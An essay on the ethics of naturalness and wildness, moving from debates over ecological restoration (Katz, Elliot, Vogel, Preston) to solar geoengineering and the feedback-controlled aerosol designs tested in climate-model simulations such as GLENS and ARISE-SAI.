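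Lee bases her definition on Aristotle's four causes: what a thing is made of (the *material* cause), what produces it (the *efficient* cause), the form it takes (the *formal* cause) and what it is for (the *final* cause). People provide all four for a plastic tree. The rebuilt dunes are a mixed case. Nobody designed the sand or the grasses, and wind and growth continue the work that bulldozers and planting crews start. But the form follows the company's plan, and the company has a purpose in carrying it out. The definition clearly separates plastic trees from wild ones, but it does not make the dunes an artefact as fully as it does a plastic tree.

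Aristotle's own test supports restoration even more strongly. He reports the thinker Antiphon's remark that if someone buried a wooden bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed. The carpenter gave the wood its shape, but not its power to grow. Marsh grass planted by a crew also grows and spreads from a source within itself, so although the crew decides where the grass starts, much of what happens afterwards is not the crew's work.

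Lee's concern extends beyond single sites. She fears that technologies able to redesign living things and matter itself could eventually replace everything natural with artefacts. She calls this *ontological impoverishment* (ontology is the study of what kinds of thing exist). If engineers replaced every wild species with a manufactured equivalent that looked the same and filled the same ecological role, the world would be just as green and perhaps less polluted, but it would have lost one basic kind of thing, the kind that owes nothing to human design.

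By this standard, one restored dune does very little harm, because many undesigned dunes remain. The loss is complete only when the last natural thing is gone, although each replacement brings that closer. Lee also needs a premise about value, because a world with fewer kinds of thing is not always worse. For example, a world without instruments of torture would not be worse for lacking them. She has to explain why natural things are worth keeping, a question Elliot and Goodin also tried to answer.

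### Vogel's gap

Steven Vogel, another American philosopher, attacks the distinction between artefacts and nature in *The Nature of Artifacts* (2003). He asks why the things humans make should count as outside nature when humans are themselves a natural species. This repeats the first half of Mill's dilemma and has the same limit. Vogel's second and better argument is that Katz ties artefacts too closely to their makers' intentions.

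Making something means carrying out an idea in a material. The maker did not create the material's properties and can't foresee every force that will act on it. Air, heat, gravity and decay start to affect an object before it is finished. The finished object therefore always does more than its maker intended. Vogel calls the gap between the intention and the result the artefact's "nature".

The philosopher Christopher Preston explains the argument with several examples in *Beyond the End of Nature* (2012). A gardener plans to grow carrots and beans, but weeds come up, and the carrot seed may not get enough warmth to germinate. Even precise engineering can have results its designers did not plan, as when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State shook itself apart in the wind in 1940.

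Vogel has a good answer to the claim that an artefact is only an instrument of human purposes. But if every artefact has a gap between what its makers intended and what it does, the gap alone can't show that a restored marsh is better than a plastic one, because plastic also fades and cracks in ways nobody intended. A larger gap isn't always better either. The Tacoma bridge departed further from its designers' intentions than a sound bridge does, but that isn't a reason to value it more.

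Vogel's idea of a *wild artefact* is more useful here. He says that making one might mean "to put natural forces into action and then to let them go". People who restore a wetland may hope for results they did not choose, such as the unexpected arrival of a beaver in Preston's example. The beaver is outside the plan, like the gardener's weeds, but the restorers welcome it. Preston uses the same argument to ask how much wildness would remain in an engineered climate.

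None of this refutes Elliot, who can agree that a restored marsh is full of unplanned life and still say that it lacks the original's history. Vogel shows that something people made can later develop without human control, but that does not change how it began.

### Three wetlands

Farmers drained the first marsh a century ago. Fifty years later, a team filled in the ditches and sowed local sedges, and nobody has intervened since. The second marsh was never drained, but a dam upstream has ended its spring floods, so a crew pumps in water every year and pulls out the reeds that would otherwise choke it. The third marsh is an exact copy of an untouched marsh. Engineers destroyed the original, built the copy and have left it alone ever since.

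If present control matters most, the first and third marshes are wild and the second is not. The second ranks highest on origin, though, because it has always been the marsh that formed there, whereas the first has a break in its history and the third exists because of engineers.

Elliot and Katz seem to disagree about the second marsh. Elliot thinks that what matters in wilderness is its causal continuity with the past, and that people can protect a place without destroying that continuity. He mentions defending the Great Barrier Reef against the crown-of-thorns starfish, which eats coral. The pumps could also count as this kind of protection. Katz thinks management and control turn a natural system into an artefact, whatever its past. Elliot's view becomes harder to defend if the pumping goes on for centuries, because more and more of the marsh's history would consist of the crew's decisions.

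The first marsh is a difficult case for both Elliot and Katz. Elliot says that even a forest that grows back by itself after people destroy it lacks the right continuity with the old one. He doesn't say whether time could make up for this. It seems reasonable that it could at least reduce the loss, because every year more of what lives in the marsh is there for reasons unrelated to the team that sowed it. Under Katz's definition, time makes no difference, because the marsh will always be something people made for a purpose.

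The Norfolk Broads in eastern England show how odd this result is. These shallow lakes are medieval peat diggings that later flooded, and until the 1950s most scientists thought they were natural. The diggers wanted fuel, not lakes, so the Broads began as a by-product rather than an artefact. A marsh that people restored because they loved marshes would be an artefact. If both were then left unmanaged for five hundred years, it is hard to see why the Broads should be more valuable because nobody intended to make them.

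A perfect copy of a marsh shows most clearly the difference between valuing a landscape for its history and valuing it for its present wildness. Once the engineers leave, the copy responds to drought, flood and new arrivals exactly as the original would have, so it is equally wild. Elliot would still rank it lower, and a reader who cares about origins should agree. But the engineers contributed less than the word "design" suggests. They decided that there should be a marsh here and that it should match the old one, whose channels had all been formed by water and plants. They destroyed the marsh's unbroken history, which someone who cares only about present wildness has no reason to miss.

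Managers would also make different choices under the two standards. Those concerned with origins have reason to protect places whose history is still unbroken, if necessary by running pumps for ever, while those concerned with wildness have reason to prefer repairs that let people leave. No later work can give the first marsh an unbroken past, but the crew at the second could switch off the pumps tomorrow and leave the marsh unmanaged again, though it might dry out.

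## What would deliberate climate control add to accidental warming?

People have interrupted the natural history of the Earth's climate, as they have that of a restored marsh. Bill McKibben argued in *The End of Nature* (1989) that greenhouse gases had left a human mark on every cubic yard of air and every square foot of soil. Forests still grew and storms still blew, but he thought people had lost the idea of a separate world that they had not made and had to adapt to. A warm spell in winter might now be partly due to power stations and cars. *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable* (Preston, 2011) quotes McKibben's claim that "the meaning of the wind, the sun, the rain" had already changed.

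Even if McKibben is right, solar geoengineering would take away some of the climate's wildness, whereas warming has mainly reduced its naturalness. People helped to make the present climate, but nobody steers it. A coal company, for example, does not choose where the rain falls. If aircraft held the average temperature at an agreed figure, someone would be steering the climate for the first time.

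David Keith, a Canadian scientist who advocates research into solar geoengineering, has described this loss himself. He told the journalist Jeff Goodell that using the technology to save Arctic sea ice would mean "the end of wildness – or at least our idea of wildness", and that people would have to admit they lived on a managed planet. He compared the future Arctic to a museum piece, and humanity to both the animals and the keepers in a zoo.

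Losing wildness is different from losing the idea of wildness. Goodell thought Keith was worried mainly about the psychological effects, and the environmental writer Jason Mark has predicted an "existential anxiety" among people who must never lose control of the weather. A secret programme would spare people that anxiety, but the climate would still be controlled, like the second valley.

A farmer who manages every acre of her land still cannot control the weather. Farming also leaves other places alone, while a cooling programme would change the temperature of every remaining wild valley. These differences weaken a reply that Preston considers, which is that people should simply get used to a managed climate. Europeans have lived among managed fields and woods for centuries, and on this view a managed climate might be a larger version of the same thing.

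### Does it matter whether anyone meant it?

In a 2000 article called "The Earth Is Not Yet an Artifact", Keith argued that deliberately using technology to shape an environment is engineering an artefact, while changing it as a side effect of other activities is only making a mess. Preston uses Lee's definition of an artefact to make a similar point, that an engineered climate would embody human intentions, unlike one warmed by accident.

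Intention could matter because it affects how much blame people deserve, or because it affects what kind of thing the climate becomes. The argument about blame is an old one in this debate. Jamieson, in *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996), discusses a common-sense objection that it is wrong to interfere dramatically with fundamental natural processes. Supporters of geoengineering reply that people are already interfering, and that they aim to restore the earlier climate. Jamieson doubts that anyone knows what the climate would now be like without people, and asks why operators who could choose a temperature would settle for the old one.

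Many people would add that accidental warming does not justify changing the climate on purpose, and that deliberate change is worse, just as running over a pedestrian on purpose is worse than doing so by accident. Jamieson rejects the second claim because he thinks people can be as responsible for what they cause unintentionally as for what they intend. A textbook chapter, *Climate Engineering and the Future of Justice*, cites his paper for the view that climate engineering is ethically distinctive because it is deliberate, but his own case is that rich countries would probably act without the consent of the poor, that the effects might be irreversible, and that people need to learn to live with nature. Only the last of these reasons is about the relationship with nature itself. Jamieson (2022) wrote that nobody had yet dealt adequately with the issues in his paper.

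Preston (2017), in *Carbon Emissions, Stratospheric Aerosol Injection, and Unintended Harms*, tests the argument about blame with the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, causing a harm as a side effect can be less blameworthy than causing the same harm on purpose. The protection applies only under four conditions:

1. The final aim is good.
2. The means are morally acceptable.
3. The person does not intend the harm.
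4. The good is important enough to justify the harm.

If a well-meaning government cooled the planet with aerosols and the rains then failed in one region, it would have intended the cooling but not the drought. Similarly, a country that burns coal to reduce poverty intends the prosperity but not the warming. Preston concludes that the doctrine may protect both from some of the blame. He reaches this conclusion by assuming strong evidence that the cooling would do more good than harm.

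A government that cools the planet with aerosols may even deserve less blame than the people whose emissions warm it. The harms of aerosols are less certain than those of continued emissions, which people are already suffering. The government might also be responding to an emergency, and its aim would be more urgent than that of people who burn fossil fuels for luxuries.

One objection is that a harm can be so close to the intended result that it counts as intended too. A harmful change in the climate is much closer to a beneficial one than warming is to economic growth. The objection seems right if weaker rains are part of how the planet cools, since an operator could hardly claim to intend only the cooling. It is less convincing if the drought is a separate accident.

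So deliberate control does not automatically make people more blameworthy for droughts and floods. But this does not show that it is harmless to nature. The second condition requires acceptable means, and Preston leaves open whether managing the climate is wrong in itself. Someone who thinks it is wrong will object even if it causes no droughts or floods.

Sulphur pollution from ships reflects some sunlight and offsets a little of the warming. Imagine two governments, on otherwise identical planets, that both let ships burn dirty fuel, one to save money and the other to cool the planet. If the ships release the same pollution along the same routes, the two climates will be exactly alike despite the different intentions. It would be odd to say that one planet has lost something precious merely because its government intended the cooling.

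The difference appears when a volcanic eruption cools both planets further. The first government carries on as before, but the second has a temperature to maintain, so it orders ships to use cleaner fuel until the volcanic particles fall out of the air. Intention matters to wildness mainly because people who want a particular result keep correcting whatever departs from it. Kaye, however, defines wildness as freedom from human intent. By that definition, the second planet loses some wildness as soon as its government adopts the aim.

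### The presumptive argument

Preston's *presumptive argument* tries to show why people who care about the natural world should start out opposed to geoengineering. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Processes that ran without people for nearly all of the Earth's history produced almost everything that environmentalists value.
2. Those processes matter morally, so people should act within limits that leave them largely intact.
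3. Climate engineering would replace some of them with processes that embody human intentions.
4. So there is a strong reason against climate engineering, although other reasons could defeat it.

The argument does not depend on harm to any particular animal or person. This helps environmentalists because, as Preston notes, the philosopher Clare Palmer has argued that they might struggle to say which future animals, species or ecosystems climate change will harm.

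Preston supports the second premise by pointing out that environmental philosophers widely share it. Paul Taylor, who held that every living thing has equal worth, defended a duty not to manipulate or manage natural systems. Tom Regan wrote of "nonmeddling". Routley thought that some worthwhile parts of the Earth should remain free from substantial interference, even interference meant to improve them. Philosophers who base environmental duties on human interests often agree. Eugene Hargrove values natural beauty because people appreciate it, but he thinks they must let geological and biological activity produce it undisturbed.

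This agreement shows what environmental philosophers tend to believe, but Preston does not present it as proof that they are right. He traces the belief to how long the Earth existed without people. The Earth is about 4.6 billion years old, and the first toolmaking ancestors of modern humans appeared about 2 million years ago, so its processes were independent of people for more than 99.9% of its history.

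These figures show that natural processes were enormously useful for producing forests, reefs and people, but not that the processes are also valuable for their own sake. A defender could compare them with Lincoln's pen, but Tucker's objection to that example applies here too, since a climate that made forests possible might be important only because the forests are.

The second premise also counts against burning fossil fuels, since greenhouse gases disturb the same processes. The argument therefore doesn't show by itself that a climate that is both warmed and engineered is worse than one that is only warmed. Aerosols would push the temperature back towards its earlier level, so an opponent of using them has to explain why this further interference would make things worse overall. The best explanation is that it would put people in control of a process they had previously only influenced.

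### The lesser evil

Preston offers two grounds for setting the presumption aside. The first is that geoengineering might be the lesser of two evils. Paul Crutzen, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist who made geoengineering respectable in 2006, said that cutting emissions was far better. Jamieson had already accepted that deliberate climate change might one day be the lesser evil, so he gave lukewarm support to research.

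The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks this reasoning invites moral corruption. People alive now can spend a few million dollars on research, congratulate themselves on facing the problem, and leave their descendants to choose between dangerous warming and dangerous technology. Gardiner also points out that the lesser evil can still be wrong. Even someone who chooses correctly between two wrongs may have done something that stains their whole life.

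Preston replies that hardly anyone proposes research as a substitute for cutting emissions. He adds that people would be less guilty of passing on the problem if they meant to use the technology in their own lifetimes. He thinks the moral stain comes from the failure to cut emissions, which has already happened.

The last reply is weaker than the others, because people who have failed for thirty years can make matters worse by failing for another thirty. But Gardiner objects mainly to the conduct of the people who create the emergency, and his objection does not show that they should refuse to act once it arrives. A surgeon whose carelessness caused an infection may still have to amputate the patient's leg. The amputation does not excuse the carelessness, and the patient still loses a leg. A justified cooling programme could likewise take away something of value.

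### Warming that nobody caused

Preston's second ground is a thought experiment that Hettinger suggested to him. Suppose people had never released large amounts of greenhouse gas, but the world was warming naturally at the same dangerous rate. Would the value of natural processes be a good enough reason not to stop the warming?

Preston thinks it would not justify refusing to act. The warming would bring drought, starvation, disease and war, and would also threaten wild species. He calls refusing to act "ecofascism by omission", because it would sacrifice people to keep the Earth's systems undisturbed. When the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston argued in 1996 that people should occasionally save nature instead of feeding the hungry, several colleagues quickly objected. People also already treat natural infections and try to rescue one another from natural floods.

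Gardiner's worry does not apply to this example, because nobody in it caused the danger or avoided dealing with it. The example leaves a direct conflict between climatic processes and the lives they threaten. If Preston's judgement is right, the value of those processes cannot justify an absolute ban on engineering the climate.

The example does not show that this value is small, because most valuable things would be worth sacrificing to save millions of lives. People would demolish a precious cathedral if that were the only way to stop a plague. The example also leaves open whether natural warming has value that is outweighed or has no such value at all. If freedom from design adds value only to things that are good for other reasons, a catastrophic warming might have no more value as a natural process than smallpox did.

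Preston's version can't show whether people have a weak preference for leaving the climate alone, because the deaths outweigh it. A version with lower stakes would be a better test of whether the process has any value. Suppose a slow natural warming would shift some forests northwards, and a cheap, perfectly safe machine could stop it. Stopping it would make winters slightly more pleasant and harm nobody, including animals. A welfarist must favour using the machine. Anyone who would rather put up with the slightly worse winters gives some weight to letting the climate take its own course.

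His example also leaves out a real option, which is to cut emissions. Cuts reduce both the danger and the interference, so the presumption is still a reason to make them first. But suppose that cuts could no longer prevent a disaster in time. Engineering today's climate would take away less naturalness than engineering the undisturbed climate in the thought experiment, because some has already been lost. If the value of natural processes gives way in the thought experiment, it should give way at least as easily in the real case.

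An *ecocentrist*, who gives moral weight to whole natural systems, may reject Preston's judgement. One of his reviewers objected that it assumes ecocentrism is wrong, and Preston notes that some people might see even extreme natural warming as wholly good because it is part of how the system works. This view can be consistent, but whoever holds it must accept the loss of polar bears and songbirds as well as people. If she valued the climate partly because it produces and sustains wild species, her own values give her a reason to interfere.

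### A loss in the world or a fault in the act?

Opponents of geoengineering often make two complaints at once, one about what it does to the world and one about the people who do it. In his 2015 paper, Katz extends his criticism of ecological restoration to geoengineering, which he calls a more radical and comprehensive example of planetary management. He says deliberate interference turns the world into a garden or a zoo that someone must continually manage. He also says geoengineering reinforces human mastery and domination of nature, and that people should learn to live with humility.

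Jamieson's main worry is also about people. Paul and Anne Ehrlich compared losing species to popping rivets out of an aeroplane. Jamieson adapts the comparison, suggesting that each large manipulation of the environment further weakens the attitudes people need to live peaceably with nature. He thinks even a successful cooling programme would make people more arrogant, and that this arrogance might do more damage in the long run than global warming. This is partly a prediction, and a frightening deployment might instead make people more cautious.

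Either fault can occur without the other. A company might launch aerosols because its owner wants power over the climate, only for the particles to clump together and fall to the ground within a week. The owner would have been arrogant to try, but the climate would be as wild as before. A council representing everyone on Earth might reluctantly approve a cooling programme to prevent a famine. Its members may not be arrogant at all, but the climate would come under human control.

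A philosophical dispute about *ecological humility* concerns the character of the people who act. In Matthew Pianalto's 2013 account of this virtue, ecologically humble people accept that they are part of nature and depend on it, are open to learning from nature and appreciating its value, and try to keep their impact on it small. The last condition seems to rule out putting particles into the upper atmosphere.

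Some virtue ethicists would replace that condition with a disposition to help the human and non-human members of one's ecological community flourish, whether by acting or by holding back. They argue that almost nothing on Earth is now free of human influence, and that people who recognise their dependence on other living things will also care for them. On this account, a humble person could support using stratospheric aerosols in a severe emergency if she wanted to protect life rather than control it. The argument concerns only her character and does not show that anyone should deploy the aerosols.

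This revision corrects a weakness in Pianalto's account, since a person can have a large impact for humble reasons. But people who care about others can still be overconfident, as some loving but controlling parents are. A humble climate engineer would also have to doubt her own predictions and be willing to stop. Meeting this standard would answer only the complaint about domination. Katz could still object that the world had come under human management, however kind the managers were.

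### Interventions that end their own need

Woodhouse argues in his 2023 thesis, *Messing with Nature?*, that many central positions in environmental ethics give no grounds for rejecting all geoengineering. He develops the argument for Taylor's theory in *Could Geoengineering "Respect Nature?"* (2025). Preston had cited Taylor's duty of non-interference to support the presumption against geoengineering, but Woodhouse replies that Taylor allowed exceptions. One is the principle of restitutive justice, which requires people who have wronged other living things to make amends. Some kinds of geoengineering might count as amends if they met strict conditions, particularly *self-obviation*, which means that an intervention should make itself unnecessary.

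Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière have proposed ethical conditions for governing geoengineering, called the Tollgate Principles. These require projects to respect the norms of environmental ethics, including respect for nature. *Beware the Toll dodgers* (2026) defends the principles as an important step in governing the technology. If Woodhouse is right, the requirement to respect nature does not rule out every project in advance.

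Filling in a marsh's drainage ditches is self-obviating because the crew can then go home, whereas a crew that pumps in water has to keep pumping for ever. Solar geoengineering on its own is like the pumping, because the warming returns if operators stop. To meet Woodhouse's condition, it would have to be part of a plan that also cut emissions and probably removed carbon. Even then it could last a long time, because the temperature is likely to stay high for centuries after emissions end unless someone removes the carbon dioxide already released.

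Preston doubts that the end of such a plan would be easy to recognise. The climate varies naturally, so operators would have to decide which climate counted as the natural one, and how much fine-tuning to do after the main programme finished. They might keep finding reasons to continue.

Clark (2025) raises a more serious problem in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*. Clark examines the common comparison between solar geoengineering and opioids, and argues that the usual arguments for the technology imply that people should use it to slow emission cuts. If rapid cuts are expensive and aerosols are cheap, a planner who wants the lowest total cost will replace some cuts with cooling, which helps prolong the need for cooling. Woodhouse's condition would therefore have to bind the planner even when a slower exit looks cheaper.

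### A duty to manage the planet

Anyone who thinks that solar geoengineering could be permissible has to accept that some planetary management is permissible. Thompson (2025) goes further and argues that humans have a moral obligation to manage the planet and can do so without hubris. But he also argues that no virtuous manager would develop or deploy solar geoengineering. If a future generation had to consider it as a lesser evil, they would face a genuine moral dilemma. The prospect of leaving them in that position is a moral emergency for people today.

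Thompson's view shows that someone can oppose solar geoengineering without opposing all management of the climate. Governments that cut emissions to meet an agreed temperature limit are already acting deliberately to keep the climate from changing. They are withdrawing a human influence, whereas spraying aerosols would add a second one to offset the first. Once emissions have stopped, the climate can run without anyone managing it. A person who values wildness can therefore accept a duty to manage the planet if that duty is mainly to withdraw human influences.

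The claim that a virtuous manager would *never* use aerosols is harder to accept. In Preston's natural-warming case, the manager has no emissions to cut, and refusing to cool the planet would let millions of people die. A manager who refused would seem to lack compassion, which is also a virtue. Thompson could reply that good managers would act early enough to avoid such an emergency. That is a fair criticism of people who keep burning coal, but it does not address warming that nobody caused.

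### Could a warmed or engineered world be better for nature?

A view is *non-anthropocentric* if it gives moral value to natural things independently of human interests. Svoboda and Haqq-Misra, in *Is Climate Change Morally Good from Non-Anthropocentric Perspectives?*, argue that such a view may not have to condemn both global warming and geoengineering. If the flourishing of plants and animals is good for its own sake, a world in which more of them flourish is better in at least that respect.

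They estimate flourishing by looking at how much plants grow. Plants take in carbon through photosynthesis and release part of it again through respiration. The difference is *net primary production*, the carbon left over for growth and for animals to eat:

net primary production = total carbon fixed by photosynthesis − carbon released by plant respiration

Worldwide, plants fix about 120 billion tonnes of carbon a year and keep about 60 billion. Svoboda and Haqq-Misra draw on climate models to compare three futures:

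| Future | Main effects on plants | Expected net primary production |
|---|---|---|
| Strong emission cuts | Less carbon dioxide for photosynthesis | Lowest |
| Continued warming | More carbon dioxide, but heat stress in the tropics | Higher |
| Continued emissions with stratospheric aerosols | More carbon dioxide, less heat stress, and more scattered sunlight, which helps plants to grow | Highest |

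So someone who values the flourishing of all living things has a reason to rank the engineered world above the warmed one, and the warmed one above a world with strong emission cuts. Svoboda and Haqq-Misra do not claim that anyone has a duty to bring about the engineered world, or that it would be better all things considered, including human suffering. They also accept that soil nutrient shortages could limit the extra growth. The oceans would keep acidifying in both high-emission futures, which might cause marine ecosystems to collapse, and warming would probably reduce the variety of species.

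Plant growth is a rough guide to flourishing. Fertiliser washing into a lake can cause an algal bloom that leaves the fish without oxygen, and a fast-growing plantation can support far fewer species than the slow-growing heath it replaced. Svoboda and Haqq-Misra treat plant growth as an indicator of flourishing and don't claim the two are the same. Still, the more weight someone gives to variety, or to the survival of particular species and places, the less this ranking should persuade them.

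Their argument shows more clearly that valuing living things is different from valuing their independence. They discuss a non-interventionist view that gives moral value only to things that exist and function without human interference. They reply that native wild plants, too, would probably grow more in the warmed and engineered worlds, so even a non-interventionist might have a reason to prefer those worlds. This is a good reply to someone who cares about native plants, but not to someone who cares that nobody controls the conditions in which they grow, because a managed climate is still managed if more plants grow in it. But someone who valued only independence would have no reason to prefer an unmanaged forest to an unmanaged desert of bare rock.

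## How much of an engineered climate would be under control?

Operators who held the planet at a chosen temperature would not control everything about its climate. How much of the climate stayed wild would depend on which quantities they controlled and how tightly. Climate scientists have designed such systems in detail but have run them only in computer models.

### Choosing a climate first

Earlier simulations usually started with a method, such as dimming the sun by the same percentage everywhere, and recorded the results. Uniform dimming that cancels the average warming leaves the tropics too cold and the poles too warm. In *Geoengineering as a design problem* (2016), Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues instead chose a goal first, then looked for a pattern of dimming that would achieve it. They argue that even with uniform dimming, the uneven result is partly a choice, since operators could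 dim less to avoid overcooling the tropics or more to cool the poles further. The climate effects of solar geoengineering can therefore be predicted only for a particular design.

They set four requirements for a design:

1. State the goals exactly.
2. Decide what to adjust in order to meet them.
3. Find a way to meet them even though nobody knows exactly how the climate will respond.
4. Check that the design works in a different climate model from the one used to develop it.

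The proposed answer to the third requirement is *feedback*, which means regularly comparing the climate with the goal and correcting any difference. A thermostat works this way, and it can heat a room without information about why the room is cold.

Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, but it warms the north more than the south and the poles more than the tropics. The main design therefore has three targets, each of them an average of surface temperature over the whole Earth:

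- **T0** is the ordinary average.
- **T1** multiplies each place's temperature by the sine of its latitude before averaging. Northern places count positively and southern ones negatively, so T1 rises when the north warms faster.
- **T2** multiplies each temperature by ½(3 sin² latitude − 1), which is −½ at the equator and 1 at the poles. It rises when the poles warm faster than the tropics.

The 2016 experiments reduced the sunlight in the model directly. In 2017, *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, by Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, applied the design to aerosols. They simulated releasing sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms reflective droplets, into the stratosphere at 15 and 30 degrees north and south. They assumed very high greenhouse gas emissions from 2020 to 2099, which would otherwise have warmed the planet by about 0.06°C a year, and aimed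 to keep all three targets at their 2020 values.

### One year of control

The controller is a short set of equations that runs once a year. Its main quantity is *optical depth*, a measure of how strongly the layer of particles blocks sunlight. A cycle has four steps:

1. **Measure.** At the end of the year, the controller calculates T0, T1 and T2 from that year's temperatures. A real system would need instruments to supply the data, and *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) suggests satellites.
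2. **Forecast.** The designers expected 0.0595°C of warming a year, and 5.26°C of cooling for each unit of optical depth. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.011, the extra optical depth needed each year to keep up with the warming.
3. **Correct.** The controller then adjusts the forecast for any error that remains. For the average temperature, the rule is:

   correction = 0.028 × (this year's error) + 0.028 × (sum of all errors so far)

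4. **Inject.** Further equations convert the required optical depths into four injection rates, one for each latitude, which stay fixed for the next year.

If the first year ends 0.2°C too warm, both terms of the correction are 0.0056, so the controller adds about 0.011 to the optical depth, about as much as the forecast step adds. The designers estimate that this would cool the planet by about 0.06°C, less than a third of the error. They chose a gentle correction, with a response time of about five years, because a stronger one would work faster but make the system less stable.

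Because the controller responds to the sum of past errors, it keeps increasing the injection for as long as the planet stays too warm. But a single hot year may be over before the correction has much effect.

The controller also reacts to an error in the same way whatever caused it. If the planet began a long natural cooling, the controller would reduce the injections to cancel it, just as it would if the operators had sprayed too much. It would therefore counteract natural changes in the climate as well as the effects of greenhouse gases.

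### How close the simulations came

The 2017 simulation met all three targets closely. The errors below are root-mean-square values, a kind of average that gives more weight to large misses.

| Target | Value to hold (kelvin) | Typical error over 80 years (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature (T0) | 288.13, or about 15°C | 0.19 |
| Difference between north and south (T1) | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Difference between equator and poles (T2) | −5.98 | 0.04 |

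Holding these values against such high emissions took 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in the final year, about two and a half times what Mount Pinatubo released in 1991. The designers' forecast was inaccurate, but the yearly corrections made up for it. Kravitz and colleagues did not test the aerosol design in a second model, because very few models represented the necessary processes. The 2016 dimming design had passed such a test, although the second model responded differently to some of the changes.

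The Geoengineering Large Ensemble (GLENS) later simulated a similar experiment twenty times. It assumed very high emissions and injections beginning in 2020, which Richter, Visioni and colleagues (2022) considered unrealistic in *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system*. Their project, ARISE-SAI, assumed moderate emissions, began injections in 2035 and aimed to hold warming at about 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Averaged over ten runs, temperatures stayed within half a degree of the goal across most of the globe. By 2069, this required injecting roughly 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year.

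The same controller injected most of the gas at 30 degrees north and south in GLENS, but at 15 degrees south in ARISE-SAI. Richter and colleagues could not say how much of the difference came from the newer version of the model and how much from the lower emissions. An operator could therefore promise a global temperature without knowing in advance where the gas would have to be sprayed. Both projects used versions of one model, the Community Earth System Model, so their success shows that the controller can steer that model, but the real climate might be harder to steer.

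People would have to choose the controller's targets, a decision that a natural climate does not require. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) describes three scenarios that use the same method. Two start in 2035, one aiming for 1.5°C of warming and the other for 1.0°C. The third starts in 2045 and aims for 1.37°C. Kravitz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they were not qualified to decide which climate goals mattered most.

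### What the targets leave out

Adjusting four injection rates can control at most four independent quantities. The atmosphere in the ARISE-SAI model has more than 50,000 grid columns, each with its own temperature, wind and rain. Many different climates would share the three averages that the controller targets, and the controller does not distinguish between them.

Some of the remaining changes result from how the designers defined the targets. Because the 2017 targets were yearly averages, the aerosols cooled summers too much and winters too little. In one of the 2016 experiments, a controller returned the tropical rain belt to its normal average position, but the belt still lay too far north in the northern winter and too far south in the northern summer.

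In the ARISE-SAI simulations, the North Atlantic stayed colder than in the reference period because an ocean current that carries heat there had weakened and only partly recovered. Parts of North America stayed warmer. Total rainfall fell, and northern South America, South Africa and the northern tip of Australia became drier, while India became wetter.

Newer findings are also mixed. McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere*, studied how the particles affect rain and wind apart from cooling the surface. They found less rain in the tropics on average and sometimes substantial regional changes, with clouds making the effect harder to predict. Contrary to earlier suggestions, they found almost no direct effect on the large-scale circulation of tropical air.

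In *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations*, Dong and Hurrell (2026) used a machine-learning model to add local detail to simulations of rainfall in the United States. In the simulations, aerosols prevented most of the projected increase in extreme rain in most regions, but reduced it only slightly in the Mid-Atlantic and the Pacific Northwest. A United Nations panel warned in its 2024 update, *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone*, that heavy use of aerosols would also deplete the ozone layer.

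Even if an operator chose the average temperature for the 2050s, no one would control the day-to-day weather. Five of the ten ARISE-SAI runs repeated the other five with only a tiny change to the starting temperature. In the matching runs without aerosols, the change was less than a trillionth of a degree. Such changes are enough to make the runs diverge, so that storms arrive on different days and in different places.

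The 2016 experiments also suggest that a controlled climate would still vary from year to year but would no longer drift towards a different average. In one model, the tropical rain belt typically strayed 0.17 degrees of latitude from its normal position when nothing disturbed the climate. Rising carbon dioxide increased this to 0.59 degrees, and the controller brought it back to 0.17. Arctic temperature typically strayed 0.60°C in the undisturbed climate and 0.70°C in the controlled one. Kravitz and colleagues note that a controller that adjusts once a year isn't designed to remove differences between one year and the next.

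That loss could matter a great deal to someone who values wildness. A controlled climate would still produce dry summers, but the controller, like the managers of the second valley, would prevent some of the slow changes that remake landscapes.

### Preston's two tales

Preston had considered the moral importance of this uncontrolled remainder in 2012, before these designs existed. He doubted that an engineered climate would be bad simply because it was an artefact, since solar panels are artefacts too and environmentalists welcome them. He turned instead to Vogel's gap between what makers intend and what their products do, and drew two conflicting "tales of artificity" from it. (*Artificity* is the state of being an artefact.)

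In the first tale, solar geoengineering is the largest restoration project ever attempted. People would deliberately change only the amount of sunlight reaching the surface. Rivers would still erode rock, species would still evolve and animals would still roam freely. Preston thought far more wildness would remain than in any earlier restoration, because the planet is so large and complex. Sea ice, polar bears and mountain trout might survive because of the project.

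In 2011 the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston made a point similar to Preston's. He wrote that some proposals sounded like a protective layer high in the sky that would let natural processes continue below more or less as before. To him this was not exactly ending nature but "arranging for it to continue – albeit with a solar shield that is an artifact".

Rolston's remark is persuasive if the alternative is rapid warming, which would end many of those processes. Plants in a greenhouse don't become artefacts because the roof is one. But the comparison is poor, because a greenhouse roof is installed once, while operators would adjust a shield every year in response to what happens beneath it. Whether nature would continue "more or less as before" also depends on which processes are meant. Evolution would continue in either a controlled or an uncontrolled climate, but in a controlled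 one some species would face conditions that operators had chosen.

In the second tale, the same gap is frightening, because if a climate always does more than its engineers intend, some of what it does may be disastrous. Engineers can remove most of the surprises from an aeroplane, but the climate is far more complex and nobody can test a whole one beforehand. Preston quotes the climate scientist Phil Rasch, who told the US Congress that geoengineering was "a gamble". One benefit Preston imagined if everything went well was that rainfall in Africa would not decline. The drying over South Africa in the ARISE-SAI runs shows how a programme could meet its temperature targets and still fail to deliver that benefit.

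De Vroey (2025), in *Unchaining the atmosphere*, draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt to develop a view close to the second tale. De Vroey argues that solar geoengineering, often presented as a way of mastering nature through science, would set off processes that nobody can predict or reverse, and would weaken people's capacity for political action. The simulations suggest that this is too sweeping a claim about temperature, since a controller can hold an average steady despite faulty predictions. The argument is more convincing about rainfall, ecosystems and politics, which have no controller.

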